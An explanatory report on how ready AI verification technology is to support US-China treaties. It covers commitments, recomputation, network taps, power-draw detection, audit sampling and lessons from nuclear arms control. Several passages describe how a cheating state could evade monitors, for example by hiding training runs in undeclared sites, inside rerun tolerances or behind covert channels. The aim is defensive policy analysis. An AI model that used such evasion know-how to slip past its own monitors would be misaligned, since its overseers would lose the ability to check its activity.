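# Readiness of AI verification technology for international treaties

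## AI verification and the treaties it would serve

AI verification means one party checking whether another follows a rule about how it builds or runs artificial intelligence. A regulator or a customer may check a company, but the hardest case is one state checking another. If two governments that distrust each other agree to limit AI development, each will want evidence that the other is keeping to the limit. A verification system for that purpose would need equipment, procedures and people, and so far only parts of it exist. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

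### Why a state would want proof

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed the idea of halting AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, includes the remark. Bessent may be wrong about China, but his reasoning describes the problem fairly. If the United States slowed down and China secretly did not, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. An official in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States.

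Good evidence of the other side's restraint would remove that reason for refusing, but not others. A government that wants to win the race will turn down even a perfectly verifiable treaty. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

A state might want to verify that a rival is not turning its civilian computers to military use, or that it is not building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*). Companies have a similar interest, since a safety rule that competitors can secretly break puts those that obey it at a disadvantage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that verification lets a compliant state demonstrate its compliance,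 besides detecting and deterring violations. At present, such a state can offer little evidence beyond its own assurances.

Verification can expose strategic information, even if it reveals only where the chips are and how many there are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects some governments to resist verification for that reason. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks ordinary talks can provide something useful with less exposure. Sheehan writes that officials cannot take the other side's assurances on trust, but can often tell from conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. That seems right, and such talks might ease some of the worst assumptions. They would still be a weak basis for a treaty limit, because a government can understand a danger very well and still cheat.

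### Why the checking starts with chips

Most proposals for AI verification start from the computing power ("compute") on which developers train and run models, because it is more tangible than the models themselves. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much to an outsider about what the model can do or tends to do.

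The Board's case for compute has five parts. Developers of the most advanced models need it, and the amount they use in training roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is visible because it sits in large clusters inside large buildings. It is physical, so a government can withhold it, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. It can be counted in chips, operations per second or memory. Finally, few companies control it. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a system would need the consent of fairly few players.

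Each of these advantages has limits. Smugglers can divert chips before anyone registers them. A developer can rent capacity in a country that hasn't signed the treaty. The Board estimates that chips with built-in verification functions would take a few years to design and spread through enough of the world's stock, and it suggests starting with reporting and tamper-resistant audit trails. Measuring the quantity of computing also doesn't establish its purpose. A meter can show that ten thousand chips ran at full power all week, but the same reading might come from a forbidden training run or a busy week of customer requests. Much of the engineering in this field is meant to distinguish between such uses without exposing the prover's files to a rival.

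### A promise about one data centre

Suppose that two states, A and B, sign an agreement that a certain data centre in A will do nothing except answer users' questions with one approved model. A is the *prover*, which must show that it complies, and B is the *verifier*, which demands and examines the evidence.

A first runs the approved model's file through a hash function, a public formula that reduces any file to a short string of characters, and gives B the string, which is called a *commitment*. B cannot reconstruct the model from the string. But if A later changes even one of the model's billions of numbers, the file will produce a different string, and B will see the mismatch at the next check.

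Once the data centre is running, A reports at regular intervals what the chips have been doing, for example that a certain group of machines spent the hour serving the approved model to users. Each report is a *declared workload*. A keeps the details (the questions, answers and settings) and sends B only a commitment to them.

Next B picks some of the records at random. It picks them after A has committed, so A cannot tidy up the ones that happen to come under scrutiny. A produces the chosen records, the two sides compare them with the commitments, and a trusted machine runs the approved model again on the same questions to see whether it gives the recorded answers. This is *recomputation*, and a modest sample goes a long way. If A used a forbidden model for one request in a hundred, and B has 300 requests run again, the chance that at least one false record lands in the sample is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰,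 or about 95 per cent. (Real chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so B has to allow some tolerance, and a clever cheat will try to hide inside it.)

The trusted machine has to be somewhere both sides accept. A does not want its model or its users' questions on B's computers, and B has no reason to believe a result from A's. Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where the checking code runs on the prover's data and releases only the verdict. Both sides can inspect that code line by line in advance, which nobody can do with a human inspector's memory. The arrangement also protects the verifier, whose tests can stay hidden from the prover. If approval of the model depended on a test for knowledge of biological weapons, the questions themselves might be dangerous, and a prover who had seen them could train the model to pass.

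Two gaps remain that a determined cheat would exploit. A commitment proves that a record has not changed since A committed to it, but not that the record was true. Recomputation also checks only the work that A declared. If A reports the work of 70 per cent of its chips and trains a secret model on the rest, every record in B's sample will still pass. B would therefore want evidence that does not depend on A's reports, such as data from a *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable, together with a count of the chips and a measurement of the power they draw. Even then, B would need some other way to find a second data centre that A never mentioned.

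### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Writers on the subject often use "verification" to cover three distinct activities. *Monitoring* is the collection of data, such as the traffic logged by a tap or the power use logged by a meter. *Verification* in the strict sense is judging from those data whether the prover has complied. *Enforcement* is the response to a finding of violation, which can range from a demand for an explanation to a cut in the supply of chips.

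In the example, monitoring can show that a run of traffic matches no declared workload. The traffic might come from a secret training run, a faulty tap or a technician who forgot to log a software update, and somebody has to decide which. Good instruments leave less to dispute, but they don't determine who decides or make anyone willing to act on the decision.

Technology can blur the line between verification and enforcement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that some verification technologies could also prevent violations, for example a chip design that blocks forbidden computations. This may appeal to the verifier, but it means that equipment a rival helped design can switch off part of the prover's national economy, which increases the prover's fear of a hidden backdoor.

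### Four things that "tested" can mean

When developers say that they have tested a verification method, they may mean any of four quite different things.

The most modest claim is that the method works in the lab, where the tap captures the traffic, the rerun reproduces the answers and everyone wants the experiment to succeed. It is harder to show that the method withstands attack. Under a treaty, the attacker would be the prover, which owns the building, employs the staff, can open the equipment at night and may have help from an intelligence service.

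The equipment must then work at a real site, with thousands of chips, failing parts, routine maintenance and paying customers who will not tolerate delays. A device that raises one false alarm a month on a test bench might raise hundreds a month across a large data centre. Finally, rival governments have to accept the result. B's experts must believe what the equipment reports, and A's must believe that it reports only what the two sides agreed.

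Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. In an example Harack gives, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran a demonstration in which the parties could inspect one another's code and then run it on private data from several organisations, without revealing the data. Harack judges that the approach could work at scale today for commercial purposes. It draws on a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields a calculation from outside view. But the industry did not design confidential computing to keep out a great power, and Harack thinks it might be "foolhardy" to bet on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the idea works between willing partners, but hardly any evidence about whether it would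 work between unwilling ones.

Experts disagree widely about that harder case. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for building verification into hardware, to a standard useful between states, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Because the estimates differ so much, it matters a good deal which kind of test a developer has passed. The following sections first cover what a treaty would require and how mature each method is, then take the four steps in order.

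### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

As of 5 December 2026, there was no public text, in force or in draft, of a binding treaty between the United States and China to limit AI development. The two governments had a dialogue, a plan for a warning channel and a broad understanding about military decisions.

The United States and China had made one earlier attempt at talks on AI, when officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington.

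Talks resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments can share that goal without limiting themselves. Among the Chinese scholars the newsletter quotes, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow exchanges on matters such as safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not let itself be drawn into compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

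The first US-China session on AI took place in September during trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported from the Chinese commerce ministry. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced a formal dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Treaty drafters would have to settle which term to use before agreeing on any numbers. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, adds that Trump meant to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

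Shortly before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Public statements still did not reveal who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20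 group of large economies in Miami.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Independent checks come closest to verification, but an outside body testing a company's model does a different job from a state examining a rival's data centres. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable.

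China has its own forum, the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as Beijing's response to an American supply-chain initiative. That origin makes it an unlikely place to negotiate an agreement limiting both China and the United States.

Sheehan judged in July that binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now", and nothing since then contradicts this. The Center for American Progress is more hopeful. It notes that Chinese state television, in a post many observers read as Beijing's terms for the September talks, asked that any rules apply equally to American companies and that third parties audit them. This could be a debating point or an opening bid for verification.

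Engineers have no agreed rule to design for. A cap on training runs would require the kind of evidence from inside data centres that commitments and recomputation can supply. The Shenzhen understanding, however, concerns who gives an order in a command post, which rerunning workloads would not reveal.

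## Deciding what violation must be caught, how surely and how soon

Nobody can say whether a verification system is good enough without an agreed rule for what it must catch. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a statistical test on a data centre's power draw that, within a day, catches most training runs hidden among customer requests. That is quick for a forbidden run that takes a month, but if the run takes six hours, the warning will usually come after the cheat has a finished model. Before anyone can call the power meter ready, the parties have to decide how large a violation it must catch, with what probability and within what time. They also have to decide how many false alarms they will accept, because a meter could catch every cheat simply by raising an alarm every day.

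### Turning a rule into something checkable

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction, has drafted a treaty with numerical limits on AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Models that existed before the agreement may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Developers have already released many of these models to the public, and nobody can recall them.

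The paper's preferred limit is on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it proposes a cap on the amount of computing instead. The cap is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much computing as the cap allows.

Even a simple cap on training operations needs careful definitions. Chips can use lower-precision number formats in which each operation takes less work, and a developer who converted everything to the standard 16-bit format could report a smaller total. The draft therefore uses the higher of two counts, the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent. It also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, because otherwise a developer could stop just below the cap, rename the model and continue. To apply that rule, an inspector would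 need to know which model each run started from.

"No run exceeds 10²⁴ operations" is a statement about everything that happens in a country, and no instrument can observe that. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into declared uses of computing, which must comply, and undeclared uses, which must not exist. Applied to the MIRI cap, this gives roughly three claims:

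- Every recorded workload at a declared site is what the prover reported, and no model's training adds up to more than the cap.
- The records account for all the work that the site's chips did.
- No large cluster of chips operates anywhere else. (The draft sets the line at the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit.)

A cheat will violate whichever claim the verifier checks least reliably. If audits at declared sites would catch a forbidden run with 95 per cent probability, and the search for secret sites would catch one with 20 per cent, a sensible cheat will use a secret site and the probability of detection will be 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues also caution that proving a model took fewer than a given number of operations does not establish that the number was the right limit.

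### How long a forbidden run takes

An H100 performs at most about 9.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. Real training falls well short of that, so 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. A thousand hidden H100s would then perform 4×10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same division gives the other cases.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ |
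|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

A cautious verifier would assume that a cheater could work faster. Scher and colleagues suppose 8-bit arithmetic and chips busy half the time, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. At that rate, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in under 12 days. The 16 chips that their draft leaves unmonitored would reach 10²² in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, which is one reason they set the limit at 16.

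Detection has to come well before the run ends, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy and hide. After an alarm, somebody still has to confirm the finding and decide what to do. If that takes two weeks, the 29-day run leaves 15 days for detection and the 12-day run leaves none. Monthly inspections would fail in either case, because a run that began the day after one visit would be over by the next.

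Hiding a training run slows it down. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the best attack on the meter was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model, so a 29-day run would take about 56 days. A disguise that works one day may well work the next, so we can't multiply the one-in-seven chance across all 56 days and conclude that escape is practically impossible.

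A meter is no use at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre must be for the usual search methods to miss it. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of that size. A thousand need only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

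These figures suggest that a cap of 10²⁴ would be hard to verify. A site with a thousand chips is hard to spot by satellite. A site with ten thousand would probably be visible, but it could reach the cap in three days. The verifier's best chance is to find a secret site during construction or to notice chips being diverted to it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips have no traceable owner. They do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state works to hide them.

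A looser cap would be far easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that set the prohibition at 10²⁷ operations. A thousand chips would need 79 years to reach that total, and even 100,000 chips, drawing about 100 megawatts, would need more than nine months. Satellites and ordinary intelligence work could do much of the checking. But a cap a thousand times higher permits much more powerful models, and Scher and colleagues prefer to err on the low side because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

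### Better algorithms shrink the run that matters

The calculation so far assumes that the danger from 10²⁴ operations stays constant. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year, according to the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. A thousand chips would need about 10 days next year, and 3 days the year after, to do what takes them 29 days now. In a little over four years, 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve today, and the 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what now takes them two years.

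Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, as much as nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

The parties could lower the cap each year, but that brings more and smaller sites under inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers are learning to spread one training run across several places, so a treaty may not be able to exempt data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. The MIRI draft goes further by restricting research into better algorithms, but in the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still warn that new methods of development could weaken the agreement. Any requirement for a verification system should probably carry a date, since equipment that meets it in the year of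 signature may be inadequate two years later, even if it still works as designed.

### Two standards from nuclear arms control

American negotiators have long called verification "effective" when it is good enough. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, traces the usual definition to Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Nitze defined verification as effective if the United States would detect the other side breaking the limits in a "militarily significant way" in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that the United States should be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

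Nitze's test allows small violations to go undetected, but larger ones must be detected early enough for a response to make a difference. Which violations are small depends on what the parties already have. In Ford's 2009 example, China had 200 to 300 warheads, so material for another 30 would not have upset the balance. For a country with no nuclear weapons, material for even one or two would matter a great deal. A cap on AI training could resemble either case. If two countries each have hundreds of models, one extra training run at last year's level may change little between them, but under a ban on superintelligence, a single successful violation might be decisive.

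The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has put such judgements into numbers. It starts from the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The agency then estimates the *conversion time*, how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

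The IAEA based the detection goals in its 2001 glossary on these estimates. It aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. When planning how many items to check, it used a detection probability of 90 per cent where it wanted a high probability and 20 per cent where a low one was enough. It usually kept the probability of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent.

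The one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days that plutonium metal requires. So even the world's best-known inspectorate set itself a slower goal than its own estimates implied. It has since moved towards setting performance targets for each state that take account of the country's nuclear industry and its cooperation with inspectors. In an AI treaty, the United States and China would probably insist on identical treatment.

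An AI treaty could copy the form of these goals, with 10²⁴ operations as its significant quantity and the 29 days as its conversion time. The numbers would have a weaker basis, because physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year.

### When cheating stops being worthwhile

No probability of detection is high or low enough in itself. It depends on what the cheat stands to win and lose. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a *covert adversary*, a party that will cheat only if it can expect to stay hidden. Such a party is deterred when

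p × C > G

where p is the detection probability, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. If the gain is worth 10 and getting caught costs 20, any detection probability above one half will do. If the gain is worth 100 and the cost is still 20, even certain detection is not enough.

This version assumes the cheat keeps the gain after being caught, whereas Nitze's standard is meant to prevent that. If detection comes early enough to stop the run, the cheat gains only by escaping detection, and the condition becomes p × C > (1 − p) × G. With G at 100 and C at 20, a detection probability of about 84 per cent is enough to deter cheating. Early detection can therefore deter a cheat whom certain but late detection would not, which is a good reason to spend money on faster detection before trying to raise the probability by the last few percentage points.

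Cankaya thinks a covert adversary is much cheaper to defend against than an open attacker, because it fails if a random check catches it even once. But a covert adversary can rehearse in secret on a copy of the equipment and use only the attacks that work.

How much a violator would lose by being caught is the least certain of the three quantities. A paper from Deep Cuts, a commission on nuclear arms control, calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes" and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The loss is also smaller if the violator can blame a technical fault. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure that requires more disclosure at each step and ends with a finding of error or malice.

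The gain from a violation may be the larger difficulty. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) acknowledges that a big enough lead in AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage. Almost no penalty would deter a government that believed this, and it might stop hiding and race openly for that lead.

### How many records to audit

At declared sites the verifier can obtain a chosen detection probability by checking enough records, as in the earlier example of the 300 reruns. In general, if a fraction f of the recorded workloads break the rule and the verifier audits n of them at random, the chance that at least one audit lands on a violation is

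1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1 per cent of workloads are in violation, 3,000 random audits have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Reaching the IAEA's high detection level of 90 per cent would take about 2,300 audits, and its low level of 20 per cent about 220. If the cheat reduces the share of workloads in violation to 0.01 per cent, the verifier needs ten times as many audits for the same chance of detection. The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of records, which makes sampling attractive for sites that handle millions of requests a day.

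The timing calculation suggests where 0.1 per cent might come from. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses a thousand of them for a forbidden run, disguising it in the records as other work. If all records cover equal amounts of work, one in a thousand is false. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching the run in its first week, the verifier must audit 3,000 of that week's records, or about 430 a day. If the verifier spread the same 3,000 audits over the month, it would reach a 95 per cent chance only as the run finished.

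The formula depends on several assumptions, the most important being that the violation appears in the record. If the thousand chips report nothing, f is zero and no number of audits will catch them.

The cheat must also be unable to predict the sample, so *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing model training, has the auditor draw it with independent randomness. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) relies on the same unpredictability. In its example, a cheat corrupts 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, and checking ten blocks has about a 65 per cent chance of finding a corrupted one. The size of the records matters too, because a cheat who could pack a month of training into one enormous record would make f tiny. The verifier should therefore divide the records into equal amounts of computing or make larger ones more likely to be selected.

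Finally, the formula assumes that an audit recognises every violation it examines. If it recognises only half, the verifier needs about twice as many audits. If the test cannot detect a certain kind of violation, more audits may not help at all. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) studied AI workflows whose outputs vary from run to run, so the checker accepts any record close enough to the output of a rerun. Attackers who knew the rule got fabricated records accepted in 3 of 15 trials when the checker made one rerun, and in 2 of 15 when it made more. The samples are small, but the limitation is general. Extra reruns measure the distance more precisely, which makes a forgery within the permitted distance more likely to pass. Every audit also carries some risk of a false alarm, and that risk adds up over thousands of audits.

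### Three inspections or seven

Even if engineers supply all these numbers, somebody still has to choose among them, and negotiators can disagree, as they did in the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 visits a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union proposed three. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union spoke of two or three.

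Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had held informal talks with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side believed that Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean maintained that the figure was eight to ten. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, but Kennedy said that no one had made it.

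Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The sampling formula supports this. In an invented example, ten of a year's 100 unexplained tremors are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test at a site they visit. Three visits would have about a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven a little over 50 per cent. Seismology gives no reason to accept one of those probabilities and reject the other. The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed few.

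Washington also saw each visit as a way to reduce doubt, while Khrushchev regarded any more than three as spying. Automatic seismic stations, then called "black boxes", did not resolve the disagreement. Khrushchev offered two or three stations, and Kennedy replied that American scientists wanted many more.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes a meeting on 15 July 1963 at which Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Three weeks later the parties signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. By then the United States was preparing a new series of larger underground tests.

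### How strict to be

The Western powers held out because they thought a weakly controlled agreement would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to an oral history published by ADST (2016), an American association for diplomatic history. In the 1980s the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that verification had not deterred Soviet violations and that these had often been militarily significant, with the SS-25 missile a leading example. For AI, the argument for strictness is strongest where one undetected run could be decisive. Scher and colleagues want to prevent such a run, so a one-in-five chance of catching it would hardly be enough for them.

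However, a government that insists on near certainty may end up with no inspections at all, as happened in 1963. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) states that no agreement is 100 per cent verifiable. It recommends asking whether detection outmatches the likely cheat, whether the treaty suits the other side's record and the stakes, and whether remedies could come in time. In a study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that a verification system is workable only if the standard is detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Krass also thought that disputes over verification often stood in for disputes about military doctrine and arms control itself. An official who dislikes a treaty can always ask for a higher detection probability. The foreword to Krass's book adds that these disputes take place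 within governments as well as between them.

Even people who want the treaty must weigh assurance of compliance against the exposure of secrets, and Daley warns that better analysis of the same data increases both. In past agreements, politics seems to have influenced this balance more than the danger of the weapons did. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored under 19, and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights, which scored 36. The researchers attribute such outliers to the political conditions of the negotiations. Their scoring weights are a matter of judgement, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

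The sensible standard probably differs between AI agreements. Daley's reference case is a pact in which both sides declare and monitor large training runs but may still carry them out. Missing a run would mean losing some warning time, so a 50 per cent chance of detection within a month might still be worth having. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same performance would miss half of all violations, and a thousand chips would have finished a banned run by the end of the month.

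## How mature each verification method is

A treaty that set a detection probability and a deadline would still need equipment that could meet them. Most candidate equipment is somewhere between an idea and a prototype.

Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). According to the National Academies' *Appendix E* (2021), a technology is at TRL 1 when its basic principle has been observed and reported, at TRL 3 after a proof of concept, and at TRL 4 when its components work in a laboratory. It reaches TRL 6 when a pilot-scale prototype works in a relevant environment, and TRL 7 when a full-scale one does. At TRL 8 the complete system has been tested and demonstrated, and at TRL 9 it is in operation.

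### What a readiness level leaves out

In nuclear arms control, for example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has rated the maturity of its own tools for checking warheads. The ratings appear in *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for the US Congress. GAO calls technology readiness levels (TRLs) 1 to 3 low maturity, 4 to 6 medium and 7 to 9 high. A device that fires neutrons into an object to look for high explosives rated high. A detector that compares an object's gamma rays with those of a known warhead rated medium, and a system that tests whether an object's radiation passes thresholds typical of a weapon rated low. NNSA officials told GAO that the ratings were approximations and were not based on a formal assessment.

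A high rating means that a device works in the setting where it was tested. It may still fail against someone trying to defeat it, and a rival may refuse to let it near a warhead. NNSA's maturity criteria include information security, the ability to confirm a warhead without revealing its design, but officials described their progress on it as nascent. They also said that they could not fully assess a tool for a treaty until negotiators had defined how inspectors would use it. *A Technology Assessment Methodology for Arms Control* (Laurie, Schofield and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by evaluating each technology in a specified arms control scenario.

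The closest equivalent for AI is *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), by a computer scientist at the University of Chester. It rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now (TRL 7 to 9), near-term (4 to 6), in need of research (2 to 3) or speculative (1). The ratings are based on published accounts, and where these disagree, Ansari uses the more cautious one. Some mechanisms have two ratings. For example, software that recognises AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic is deployable now if the computer's owner cooperates, but only near-term if the owner tries to fool it. Under a treaty the owner is the prover, so the lower rating is the relevant one. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

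Where no published rating fits a method, the rating below is the author's own estimate. Each estimate uses GAO's three bands and is listed with its evidence.

### Taps, commitments and recomputation

Cankaya's design of June 2026 combines the commitments and recomputation described earlier into a full system. When a user's question reaches a monitored cluster of a few hundred chips, a tap on the cable copies the passing data, sorts the packets into groups and hashes each group. The tap cannot distinguish the question from a software update or another customer's file.

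The tap sends the hashes to the verifier and the prover at the same time, over a fibre that splits in two. The hashes carry no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message. Each side records the time of arrival itself. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. It then stores the traffic with a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job.

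Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its challenge down a one-way link into a sealed evaluation room. The room is in the prover's own building and may need only three racks of servers. The prover feeds in the original data for the chosen hashes. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, piece the question and answer together, and run the declared model again. Other software then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the job was a permitted one. If all is well, the verifier learns little more than that the challenged hashes passed. (How two rivals can both rely on the computers in that room is a separate problem.)

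If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If a rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the prover may have lied about the job or a component may have failed. They also have to investigate if the computers in the room give conflicting results, in which case no verdict leaves the room.

The stored hashes let the verifier recheck old records with better software, so a cheat must also evade detection by future software. The design also gives some evidence about undeclared work, because a hidden job must send its results somewhere and traffic that no declared job explains would stand out. The prover might use another route, such as radio or the power line. Cankaya considers it far more achievable to hold such channels below kilobits a second than to close them completely. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte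 model would take about 250 years, although a short text answer would take only seconds.

Many of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse taps its exchange network in Frankfurt with 60 devices, and about 100 American telecoms providers use taps for lawful interception. Researchers have mostly solved the problem of hashing traffic at full speed on simple hardware, though Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does it. The design also needs an "active warden", a device that strips hidden signals out of packet headers and timing. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable switch. A treaty would probably need one with its logic fixed in the circuitry, which nobody had built by June.

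Cankaya's cost estimate is also uncertain because it holds only if total traffic in and out of the monitored machines is at most about 100 times the expected customer traffic, and public figures on the actual mix are lacking. Training is harder to monitor than answering questions because it requires the chips to exchange enormous amounts of data with each other. The verifier must either treat the whole training cluster as one unit, with taps only at its edge, or tap the much faster cables inside. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds.

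Rounding complicates recomputation. Chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and sometimes the model's answer. Cankaya proposes recording what determines the order: the type of chip, the exact model file, the way the model is spread over the chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while a model is serving users. With this information, an emulator exactly reproduced the results of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the emulator is a slow proof of concept. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, Roy Rinberg of Harvard has also built a prototype that handles such variation.

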